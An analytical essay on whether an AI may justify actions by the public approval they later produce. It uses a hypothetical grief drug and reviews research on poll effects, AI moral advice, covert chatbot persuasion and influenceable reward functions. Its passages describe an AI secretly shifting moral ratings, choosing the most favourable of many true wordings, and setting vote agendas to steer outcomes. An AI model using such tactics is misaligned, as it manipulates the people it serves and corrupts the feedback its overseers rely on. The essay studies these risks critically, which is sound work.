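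An honest forecaster can rarely say that something will definitely happen, and people may react differently to a likely outcome than to a certain one. If the AI announces that a ban on the grief drug is 95% likely, people who wanted the drug may want it more, whereas they might accept the ban if the AI exaggerated and called it certain. A small change in the announced probability could then reverse the reaction, and such a jump can leave an AI with no self-consistent forecast.

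However, the studies had only about 25 and 32 people per group, so establishing a sharp threshold at certainty would take much better evidence. The announcement that the drug will go on sale also differs from the cases they tested, because it takes no obvious freedom away from people who object to the drug. Those people may neither rationalize nor rebel. Their attitudes once the drug is on sale are a separate question.

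Weak evidence suggests that forecasts of events have little effect on average. Besides the poll figures, Rothschild and Malhotra originally tested telling people the probability that each policy would pass, and reported that this did not change support. Their published article omits the comparison. The average could also change little if some people rationalize a probable outcome and others resist it.

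### Predicting what the listener will do

An AI could also make a forecast about the person who hears it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied this in four experiments with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes or only box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B.

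In the first experiment, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% and 15%. Across both experiments, the AI's presence multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Participants didn't see the prediction before they chose, and there was no real predictor, so thinking that an AI might know what they would do was enough to produce the effect.

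Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In three everyday scenarios, including a job interview and a coupon for mobile data, 10.6% of choices went against the safer option with no predictor, 26.7% with an AI predictor, and 36.6% with a human expert.

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw after each one what the AI had predicted. For half of them it always predicted that they would take one box, and for the rest it always predicted that they would take both. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although the predictions never changed. The improvement came from the group predicted to take both boxes, 69% of whom did so by the final round.

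But the participants had a financial reason to adapt. If the AI always predicts two boxes, box B is always empty, and anyone who takes only that box earns nothing. People aren't paid to agree with a forecast of their moral verdict. The task also had no moral content. The experiments therefore show that a prediction can change how people reason about a choice, but not that "you will come to accept this drug" would change anyone's mind about the drug.

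### When the AI gives a verdict of its own

An announced forecast of 45% describes other people's opinions, but some listeners may hear it as the AI's own judgment that the drug is not quite acceptable. So it also matters how strongly people respond when an AI gives its own moral verdict.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, had 1,269 people judge the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push one person to their death in front of it. Participants first read advice for or against pushing the person. When ChatGPT gave its advice without an argument, 77% approved of the sacrifice after advice in favour and 23% after advice against. When it added an argument, the figures were 70% and 27%, so the argument did not make the advice more effective.

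These gaps of 54 and 43 points are far larger than any in the poll experiments. The study had no group without advice, so we can't tell how much of each gap came from advice raising approval and how much from advice lowering it. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports that reasons also made no difference when people thought the advice came from a human moral advisor. Krügel and his co-authors suggest that any advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

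Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, got a different result with 165 people in Russia. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas aloud and then on a private form. Some joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, four of them before the participant's turn. Others first heard a supposed AI give a verdict, either alone or with a sentence or two of reasons. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that most people would reject.

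The AI that gave reasons influenced people much more than the AI that gave only a verdict (Cohen's d = 0.80), and about as much as the unanimous actors did. Venerina and colleagues compared these three groups only with one another, so their result doesn't show how far a bare verdict moved people, or whether it moved them at all. They also describe their index as based on the control group's answers, which makes it hard to tell exactly what it measures.

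One explanation for the disagreement is that people were torn over the footbridge, so a verdict without reasons could move them either way. In the Russian experiment, the AI contradicted what most people already believed. In interviews, people who had heard only its verdicts called it a "soulless machine" or guessed that its developers hadn't finished training it. With the grief drug, a verdict alone might sway somebody who has no idea what to think, but the widow, who already has a view, would want to hear a reason and might not accept it.

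In the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from those on the private forms, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. Many people agreed with the group aloud but privately kept their own view. A poll that people answer in front of others could therefore overstate how far an announcement has changed their moral judgment.

### What arguments add

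The strongest evidence that AI can change moral judgments for more than a few minutes comes from conversations in which the AI argues for a moral view. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, and the other argued for whatever produces the most well-being overall. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

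The groups began with almost identical views. After the discussions, those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on a measure of rule-based judgment, which puts their average member above roughly 82% of the other group. Those who had talked to the other chatbot scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on a measure of concern for overall well-being. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. In a second study, Lyu and colleagues found that such shifts carried over into judgments of social and political policies.

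Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot could make people's judgments of single cases stricter or more lenient. In one case, a manager promotes a poorly performing relative. The 53 participants rated how immoral each case was on a nine-point scale, then discussed some cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Both changes lasted at least two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed what it was doing.

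However, the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer twice. Ratings of the cases that people discussed with the neutral chatbot stayed at 5.4, but an average that starts near the middle would hardly reveal such drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The fall of 0.4 points is small enough that drift could matter. The rise of 1.2 points is harder to explain this way, although it comes from only 26 people.

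Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect in conversations like these comes from the facts it uses. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments in which a chatbot moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, it lost more than half of its effect. On legalizing psychedelic drugs, the closest of these questions to the grief drug, sceptics' support rose by nearly 15 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

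People have to engage in a conversation with an AI for its arguments to move them much. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of a certain economic policy whenever it came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

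Openness can weaken persuasion, though. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy questions in which telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The open conversation in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's experiment probably worked better than eight weeks of ordinary use because it focused on the policy, which may seldom have come up during those weeks. An announced figure for the grief drug contains no arguments and takes a second to read. If it moves people as much as a conversation does, the reason must be what they infer from it.

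### What slope to expect for a new option

None of these experiments measured a response function for a moral option that people had never considered, but the poll results can give a rough idea of one. The table assumes that without a forecast, 45% of people would accept the drug and people would think opinion is evenly split.

| Slope | Basis | Approval after announcing 45% | Self-consistent forecast | Approval after announcing 80% |
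| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 | average of three policies | 44.3% | 44.2% | 49% |
| 0.225 | free trade | 43.9% | 43.5% | 52% |
| 0.314 | people with no initial leaning | 43.4% | 42.7% | 54% |
| 0.4 | the invented bandwagon public | 43% | 41.7% | 57% |

For the slopes that come from real people, announcing the baseline lowers approval by less than two points. The baseline and the self-consistent forecast differ by at most 2.3 points, which an ordinary survey of a thousand people could easily miss. The forecast would therefore change very little if the AI allowed for its own effect instead of ignoring it. At the lowest slope, Heitzig's interval would run only from 44.2% to 45%.

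False forecasts can do harm even when the slope is gentle. Announcing 80% would produce a majority for the drug in two of the three realistic cases, but the announcement would be wrong by at least 25 points, and anyone who ran a survey afterwards would notice.

A company can choose between several accurate forecasts only if the slope is above one somewhere. In the steep public, raising the announced forecast from 20% to 80% raises approval by about 71 points. In Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, the same increase raised support by 8 points, or by 19 among people with no initial leaning. A company therefore seems unlikely to have a choice of verdicts when people hear one figure once.

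The slope could be steeper outside a survey, where people hear a figure many times, argue about it with their families and see campaigners react to it. It could also be shallower, because people who have just read a number in a survey may go along with it on the next screen and forget it within a week. Repeated announcements also amplify other influences. Suppose a bereavement charity's endorsement of the drug would by itself add ten points to approval. If the AI keeps announcing the latest level, approval eventually rises by 11.6 points at a slope of 0.135 and by 14.6 at 0.314.

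The direction of the effect seems more predictable for polls than for other announcements. Where poll figures had a clear effect, people moved towards the announced majority. An uncertain restriction might move the same people the other way. The largest risk may come from people who mistake the forecast for advice, because even a tenth of the 54-point gap in the footbridge experiment would exceed the effect of the honest announcement in every row of the table.

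### An experiment that would measure it

To measure the response function for the grief drug, researchers would need a large sample of people who have never heard of it. Everyone would read the same description, written by someone with no stake in the result, because the wording can also change the verdict. One group would then judge the drug without hearing an approval figure, as a baseline. Each person in the other groups would hear that current approval is 20%, 35%, 45%, 49%, 51%, 65% or 80% before judging it.

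Comparing verdicts from people shown a 20% forecast with verdicts from people shown an 80% forecast gives the average slope, which is how far verdicts move per point of forecast. Comparing 49% with 51% shows whether people react to the word "majority". If the true slope is 0.135, the researchers need about 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a five-point jump at the halfway mark, they would need nearly 1,600 people in each group.

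Other groups would hear the same figures as forecasts of opinion in ten years, or hear that a ban is certain, 95% likely or 50% likely. Some would hear that a polling company produced the number, and others that an AI did. The researchers should also ask participants what they think the AI's own view is, to find out how many mistake its forecast for its own moral verdict.

Rothschild and Malhotra could ask for people's views before showing them a figure because most people already had some view of free trade. With a new drug, people might feel bound by their first answer, so it is better to ask only after the announcement, even though researchers then can't see who changed their mind. Researchers can partly make up for this by comparing groups that might react in opposite ways, such as religious and non-religious people, and by counting how many people have no opinion. They should keep answers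 private and ask again two weeks later.

Most of the announced figures would be false, which is a serious drawback in a study of moral judgment. Arnesen and colleagues' use of small groups suggests a way to avoid this. The researchers could first ask many groups of 20 people the question. If the true baseline is 45%, about 6% of the groups will show approval of 25% or less, and another 6% will show 65% or more. The researchers could then tell later participants the real result from one of these groups. However, participants who know how small the group was may ignore its result, and Arnesen and colleagues didn't give the group size.

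Even a large survey of isolated individuals can't show what happens when an announcement starts a campaign. To study that, researchers would have to announce different figures in different towns or online communities and let people talk for several weeks before asking for their verdicts. They would need many communities for each figure, because people who talk to each other don't give independent answers. This would cost far more, but a slope above one is most likely to appear where people can react to each other as well as to the forecast.

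## Whether approval that an action itself produced should count

Suppose the AI keeps its forecasts to itself. It finds that 45% of people would accept the grief drug today, but expects 60% to accept it after a year on sale. It releases the drug for that reason, and a year later a survey finds that 60% do accept it. The forecast was right, but approval would have stayed at 45% without the release, so the AI justified the release by approval that only the release could produce.

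### Opinion before and after a change

People often resent a new restriction less once it takes effect. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, combined survey answers from 49,674 people with six experiments on another 4,629. They found stronger opposition to measures governments were planning than to measures already in force.

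The survey covered 26 European countries in 2005 and again in 2006. Belgium, Scotland and Spain were planning smoking bans in indoor workplaces at the time of the first survey and had introduced them by the second. According to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*, a summary of the research for animal advocates, average opposition fell by 6% in Belgium and 17% in Scotland, but did not fall significantly in Spain. The researchers suspect that the argument continued in Spain because its ban was only partial.

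In the experiments, people in Britain or Germany read about a policy that would take effect in a year or had taken effect a year earlier. The policies included a tax on meat, compulsory vaccination, a speed limit on German motorways and a ban on driving to work. Across the experiments, resistance was 16% lower among people who read that the policy was already in force. For vaccination and the speed limit, this held whether or not people generally supported such measures.

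Granulo and his co-authors think that before a change, people focus on what they will lose, and that after it they focus more on what society gains. They tested this with a ban on driving to work. People who read about a future ban thought more about their personal losses than people who read about an existing one. Asking people to write about those losses increased their resistance, while telling them about the intended benefits reduced it. Böhm explains in Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) that people pay less attention to the losses once the rule is in place.

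But nobody in the experiments had lived under these policies. Reading that a ban is a year old teaches people almost nothing about how it worked, though they can infer that the government hasn't repealed it. So at least some of the drop in resistance happens without experience of the policy. The smoking bans are harder to interpret, because Belgians and Scots had time to find out what smoke-free workplaces were like.

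*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) covers a much shorter period, the days just before and just after a change. San Franciscans rationalized a ban on plastic water bottles more once it had begun, playing up its advantages and playing down its drawbacks. Ontarians did the same with a smoking ban, and Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. The 2012 experiments had suggested that people rationalize a restriction they regard as certain, but here the rationalization increased again when the expected change arrived. People can't learn much about a presidency in its first few days, so experience is a poor explanation for the increase.

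Most of these studies are about restrictions, so they may be better evidence about withholding the grief drug than about releasing it. People who wanted the drug might be furious about a planned ban and much calmer a year later.

Approval can also grow because people come to depend on the new thing. *Attitudes towards the public-private mix for retirement income in Europe* describes how people who rely on a pension scheme tend to support it, partly because switching to another would be costly. Something similar could happen if employers cut bereavement leave to a week because the drug exists. Many workers would then need the drug to cope and would want it to stay on sale.

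Still, people don't get used to everything. *Reactions to policy action*, a study of backlash against climate policy, contrasts Germany's law on closing coal plants, which has not met a major backlash, with a proposed heating law that has. It suggests the coal law may have fared better because the government involved and compensated the affected groups. An AI that expected people to accept whatever it released would sometimes be wrong.

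### Popper on moral futurism

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper used the term *moral futurism* for the idea that something is right because it will prevail. He compared it with the older idea that might is right. The only difference is that moral futurism defers to the people who will be in power rather than those in power now.

Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows a course we can predict but not change, and Marx was one of his main targets. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* quotes him as objecting less to Marx's failed predictions than to Marx having "misled scores of intelligent people" into thinking that prophecy was the scientific approach to social problems.

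Popper's argument against moral futurism holds even if the prediction is correct. If we knew for certain which moral standards would prevail, we would still have to decide whether to adopt them, and that is a moral decision that no fact about the future can settle. Someone who was sure that a brutal society was coming could refuse its standards and try to preserve better ones.

An AI that releases the drug has even less of an excuse than a historicist, who can at least say that the future will come whatever anyone does. The AI is choosing whether to create a future in which 60% of people accept the drug, so it can't treat that future as already settled.

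Popper's argument still allows later opinion to count as evidence. Someone in 1800 who correctly predicted that almost everyone would one day condemn slavery had a reason to reconsider it, provided they expected people to reach that view by learning and reflecting. The prediction would have been no evidence about whether slavery was wrong if they expected a dictator to impose the view. So the AI needs to know why people will approve of the drug, as well as how many will.

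### Being glad afterwards

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when a person can rely on their own later approval. One evening, she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realized she would be glad the next day if she worked, and took this as a sign that she should. Her reasoning seems good.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old is considering having a baby and predicts that she would love the child and be glad she had it. Her prediction is correct and her gladness would be reasonable, but she should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

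The girl seems to rely on a principle Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and don't expect to be a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may be true of beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. But what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that changes. A mother can reasonably prefer a life with her actual child to a life that would have been better overall. Before she conceives, she has no such child to love, so she does not yet have that reason for the preference.

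The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties. If later gladness determined what she should do, she would have to both conceive now and wait. She also can't just choose whatever would make her gladder. In another of Harman's examples, Mary is barely managing to support four children, and a fifth would leave the whole family much worse off. Mary should stop at four, even though she would love a fifth child so much that she would be gladder about having it than about prudently stopping.

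The public's verdict on the drug could work the same way. Suppose 60% would accept the drug after a year on sale, but only 35% would accept it if the AI had withheld it for a year, because people had got used to doing without it. A majority would then support the AI's decision whether it allowed the drug or withheld it.

Harman thinks that later gladness is usually good evidence. Working on the paper was the better choice, which explains both why she should do it and why she would be glad. Similarly, a mother who takes the grief drug may be glad because she could look after her children. But a widower who takes it may be glad because he soon remarried and had a daughter, and he can't now wish that she didn't exist. His gladness is just as reasonable as the mother's, but it was not a reason to take the drug on the day of the funeral.

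Harman says several things can spoil the evidence, including love and attachment. The gladness might also be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, or the person might no longer be able to identify with who they would otherwise have been. One of her examples is a drug that distorts people's perceptions so that they make terrible decisions and are glad they took it. The grief drug need not be so drastic, but it does change the feelings with which its users would judge it, and someone who no longer feels a loss may be less able to judge whether it was worth feeling.

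Attachment can also affect people who never take the drug. It is hard to call the drug wrong when your sister has taken it and is doing well. Harman describes a similar difficulty in debates about curing deafness in babies. Some deaf adults are glad that nobody cured them, and they hear support for a cure as a rejection of who they are. Harman thinks parents should choose the cure, a view she acknowledges is controversial. She argues that we can value people as they are and still choose differently for others. Likewise, people could be happy for a sister who took the drug without approving of the drug, though a survey might not separate the two attitudes.

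A simpler rule would forbid justifying an action by a fact that depends on the action. This would rule out the AI's 60%. Harman doubts that the rule identifies the mistake, because in some cases a person might have the misleading preference whatever they did. Read strictly, the rule also seems to exclude too much, including Harman's gladness about having worked on the paper, which depended on working on it.

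### When experience corrects a fear

Some fears about a new thing are wrong, and people may find this out only after somebody has tried it. Suppose many opponents of the grief drug think its users will forget the dead. A year after its release, they see that widowed neighbours who take it still talk about their husbands and keep their photographs, and they change their minds. If we ignored that change because the release caused it, we would give more weight to their mistake than to what they learned.

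Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further. They cite the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that people form their goals while acting and adjust them in light of the results. If Dewey was right, most people have no settled view of the grief drug for an AI to respect, and would form one by living with the drug. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that choosing something tends to make people value it more, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as most people's are about a new option. This evidence supports both sides of the argument, because people who are unsure have the most to learn but are also the easiest to sway.

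We also normally give our future attitudes some weight, as when a young person saves for a retirement they don't yet care about. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks the philosopher Derek Parfit was partly right, and that our future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions.

The AI could also learn from people who have already had the experience. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that even if a woman can't imagine motherhood, she can decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they may not realize that they could reasonably be glad their children exist even if having them wasn't the better choice. Researchers who interview the drug's first users should therefore ask whether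 they are glad they took it, and also how they slept, how their children coped and what they remember of the dead.

To separate learning from getting used to the drug, researchers could also ask people who haven't lived with it. Suppose approval rises from 45% to 60% in the country where the drug is on sale. A panel in a similar country without the drug hears an accurate account of the first year, including what went badly, and 54% approve. Facts learnable from a report would then explain about nine of the fifteen points. The other six might come from habit, dependence or attachment, or from things people can learn only at first hand, and this comparison can't distinguish between those causes. Comparing towns where the drug worked well with towns where it worked badly would also help. If approval rose equally in both, people were probably not responding to the results.

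### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should aim for when its actions can change what people want. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI takes a series of actions and earns a reward for each step. In the standard model, the way of calculating rewards never changes. In theirs, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, it depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI can affect. The model has five parts:

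- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person's state of mind from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), how good that step is according to somebody in state of mind θ.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob would now score each showing at −100, but as a believer he would score it at 100. They call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. They say that an AI *influences* somebody if that person's states of mind develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

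The model describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues think it could easily be adapted to the combined preferences of a group. Suppose the public is wary of the grief drug at first and scores a year of sales at −1. After one year of sales, people are used to the drug, and from then on they score each year of sales at +1. A year without sales always scores 0, and if the drug isn't sold, the public stays wary. The AI is planning the next five years. The table applies the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare.

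| Rule | Whose preferences count | Score for selling the drug | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | those people have in each year | −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | sell |
| Final reward | those people end up with | 5 | sell |
| Initial reward | those people start with | −5 | withhold |
| Natural shifts | those people would have had without the drug | −5 | withhold |
| Constrained real-time reward | those people have in each year, but the AI must not change them | ruled out | withhold |
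| Myopic reward | those people have now, looking only one year ahead | −1 | withhold |
| Privileged reward | those the designers consider correct | −5 or 5 | depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | all of them, and none may rate selling below doing nothing | −5 and 5 | withhold |

The two rules that favour selling the drug would also favour Bob's conversion, though the real-time rule would do so only if the AI planned far enough ahead. The final-reward rule is more permissive because people's earlier opinions don't count under it. If people hated the drug for four years and approved of it only at the end, the AI would count all five years as successes.

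A rule that the AI should follow people's initial preferences can entrench whatever they wanted at the start. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing them to him, even if he later loses interest. The rule can also lead the AI to change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his present ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Following the preferences he would have had without the AI gives the same result, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

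An AI that looks only one step ahead can still influence people when doing so raises its reward immediately. A platform, for example, can win clicks today with misleading headlines, even though readers will trust it less tomorrow. But looking further ahead can make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Under real-time reward, selling the grief drug breaks even over two years and is better than withholding it over three or more. For a class of cases with two states of mind, Carroll and colleagues prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the new state if it allows a higher long-run average reward than the AI could earn without causing it.

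The constrained rule and ParetoUD (short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability) protect people better, but they often leave the AI unable to act. For example, they would forbid it to make seat belts compulsory if people disliked the idea at first and came to support it only through using them. Privileged reward, the category in which Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition, can work well if the designers choose the right preferences, but the other rules were meant to determine which preferences are right.

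The scores also leave out what kind of change the public has gone through. If we keep every number in the drug example but replace the drug with seat belts, the rules that favour going ahead look sensible, but if we replace it with conspiracy theories, they seem to permit brainwashing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right rule may sometimes be impossible to identify from the structure of the model alone. Somebody has to judge whether the change of mind was legitimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

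Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD is too conservative, because doing nothing always passes its test and in practice little else would. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of people's well-being, within limits. One limit, *reflective endorsement*, restricts how dissatisfied people may be when they look back with the preferences they end up with. Others restrict manipulation and conflict between a person's own wants and values. Later approval is then necessary for acting, but not sufficient. The grief drug would meet this requirement in the five-year example, so the decision would depend on the other limits. The designers would still have to say how much manipulation is too much and whether getting people used to something counts as manipulation.

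Sometimes a change of answer has no moral significance. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time, with more changes on the harder comparisons. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others changed more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither depending on whether the person has adopted new values or was tired or distracted.

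Random changes in people's answers mostly cancel out in a large survey, so they wouldn't explain a rise from 45% to 60%. They matter more for an AI assistant that serves one person and might mistake a careless answer for a real change of opinion.

### The options nobody tried

Suppose the AI invents 100 options, builds the 60 it expects people to accept after a year of use, and withholds the other 40. People accept all 60, so the company reports that the forecasts were 100% accurate. The table also shows what would have happened if the AI had built the other 40.

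| | Built | Withheld | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Accepted after use, or would have been | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Correct forecasts | 60 | 25 | 85 |

A panel that judged the 60 options before their release would have rejected 12 of them. By that standard, the AI was right about 48 of the 60, or 80%. People later changed their minds about those 12 options, but the company can't tell from its record whether they did so through learning, habit or dependence. Unless it asked a panel in advance, it can't even identify the 12, because once everyone has lived with a product for a year, it is too late to find out what they would have thought before.

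The AI also made 15 mistakes about the options it withheld. People would have accepted those options after using them, but no survey could show this because nobody had used them. A bank has the same problem with loans it refuses, since it never learns which applicants would have repaid. The mistakes can also last. If the AI wrongly concludes that people will reject anything that interferes with mourning, it will never build such a thing and so never see evidence that it was wrong.

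The perfect record does show some skill. People would have accepted 75 of the 100 options after use, so an AI that picked 60 at random would have had only about 45 successes. But if people came to accept every option after use, an AI choosing by coin toss would also have a perfect record.

If the company built all 100 options as a trial, it would find that the AI was right about 85 of them. This is a fairer measure of how well the AI predicts acceptance after use, but it still counts as successes the 12 options that the panel would have rejected. The 15 that the AI wrongly withheld may include good things that people needed to try and bad things that they would have got used to, and an AI that learned from this trial would build both kinds.

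An easier check would be to build a few of the withheld options, chosen at random. If the company tried 8 of the 40, it would find three acceptances on average, which correctly suggests a total of 15. But it could also find one or five, which would suggest a total of 5 or 25. These trials would have to be small and easy to reverse, which may be impossible for something that changes how a town mourns. The company could ask for volunteers, but people who volunteer to try a grief drug probably approve of it more than most people do.

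Before each release, the company could also record the panel's verdict and the AI's reasons for expecting the verdict to change. Suppose the AI predicts that people will come to accept the drug because they see that its users still remember the dead. A year later, researchers can check whether the users do remember, and whether the people who changed their minds are the ones who had seen this.

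## How choosing and wording options around a forecast changes the verdict

An AI that describes the grief drug to a panel can sway the verdict even if it keeps its forecast secret and says nothing false. It can draft many true descriptions, forecast the approval each would get, and show the panel the one with the highest forecast. It can also decide which other options the panel sees and in what order. The company could still truthfully report that nobody on the panel heard a prediction.

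### Picking the best of twenty wordings

Suppose 45% of people accept the drug on average across all possible accurate descriptions of it. Acceptance varies between descriptions along a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, so about one description in six would get a majority. The AI writes 20 descriptions and forecasts the acceptance rate for each. If its forecasts are perfect, it can pick the description with the highest rate, which on average is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 54% (45 + 1.87 × 5). The best of four descriptions would average just over 50%, and the best of a thousand about 61%.

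Forecast errors reduce the gain because they sometimes lead the AI to pick a description that is worse than forecast. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of e points, the gain is 1.87 × 5²/√(5² + e²).

| Typical forecast error | Approval of the chosen description | Approval the AI predicted for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| 2 points | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| 5 points | 51.6% | 58.2% |
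| 10 points | 49.2% | 65.9% |

The last column assumes that the AI takes its forecasts at face value. The highest of 20 forecasts is usually inflated by error, so the actual result tends to be lower. An AI that knows how inaccurate its forecasts are can correct for this by moving them all towards 45%, but it would still pick the same description. It can also make up for poor forecasts by writing more descriptions. With a ten-point error and a thousand descriptions to choose from, it would still get 52%.

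### Setting the order of the votes

The AI may also control which options people compare. Suppose three people must decide whether to allow unrestricted sale of the drug, allow it only on prescription, or ban it.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | free sale | prescription | ban |
| Ben | prescription | ban | free sale |
| Cleo | ban | free sale | prescription |

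Cleo would rather ban the drug, but thinks that if it is legal, doctors shouldn't decide whose grief deserves treatment. In pairwise votes, free sale beats prescription, prescription beats the ban, and the ban beats free sale, each by two votes to one.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. To get free sale, they first hold a vote between prescription and the ban. Prescription wins and then loses to free sale. To get the ban, they start with free sale against prescription. To get prescription, they start with the ban against free sale.

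Voters who look ahead can change which option wins under a given order. In the order meant to produce free sale, they would realize that choosing prescription in the first round leads to free sale in the second. They would therefore treat the first round as a choice between free sale and the ban, and the ban would win. But each of the three orders still produces a different winner, so an AI that can predict how far ahead people look can still control the outcome.

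The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result in 1976. He treated options as points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as how fast the drug works and how strictly doctors control it. Each of three or more voters has an ideal point, prefers options closer to it, and votes by that preference whenever the group chooses between two options. McKelvey also assumed that no option is a median in every direction, so any option has some line through it with more than half of the voters' ideal points on one side. Under these conditions, somebody who knows everyone's preferences and sets the agenda can lead the group from any option to any other through a series of majority votes.

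With three voters, any two like an option as much as its mirror image across the line joining their ideal points, so they both prefer a point slightly closer to that line than the mirror image. By appealing to different pairs in turn, the agenda setter can move the outcome further out until it is so bad that all three voters prefer whatever the agenda setter wanted from the start.

This power disappears if people disagree about only one thing. If the whole dispute is about how fast the drug should work, for example, the median voter's favourite speed beats every other, provided somebody puts it on the agenda. In a large public with views spread fairly evenly around a centre, the agenda setter would also need a long and suspicious series of votes to reach an extreme result. A more realistic worry is that the AI will leave out an option. If it never mentions prescriptions, the ban beats free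 sale, and if it never mentions a ban, free sale beats prescriptions.

### How much wording and order matter

The wording of options affects even philosophers' choices in moral dilemmas. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease would kill 800 people unless somebody acted. Participants could save 200 of them for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In the first such scenario they read, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned how many people would "be saved", and 79% chose it when the options mentioned how many would "die". The figures for the other participants were 43% and 83%.

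The order of cases mattered too. Participants judged whether to divert a runaway boxcar so that it killed one person instead of five, and whether to push someone in front of it, as in the footbridge dilemma. The share who rated the two actions as equally good or bad was 24% among those who read about diverting first and 45% among those who read about pushing first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, but the wording and order of the cases influenced them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were no less influenced.

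The two wordings may differ slightly in meaning. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect in the second such scenario people read. Instead, answers to the second scenario shifted towards those given under the opposite wording, as if people's first answer had anchored them.

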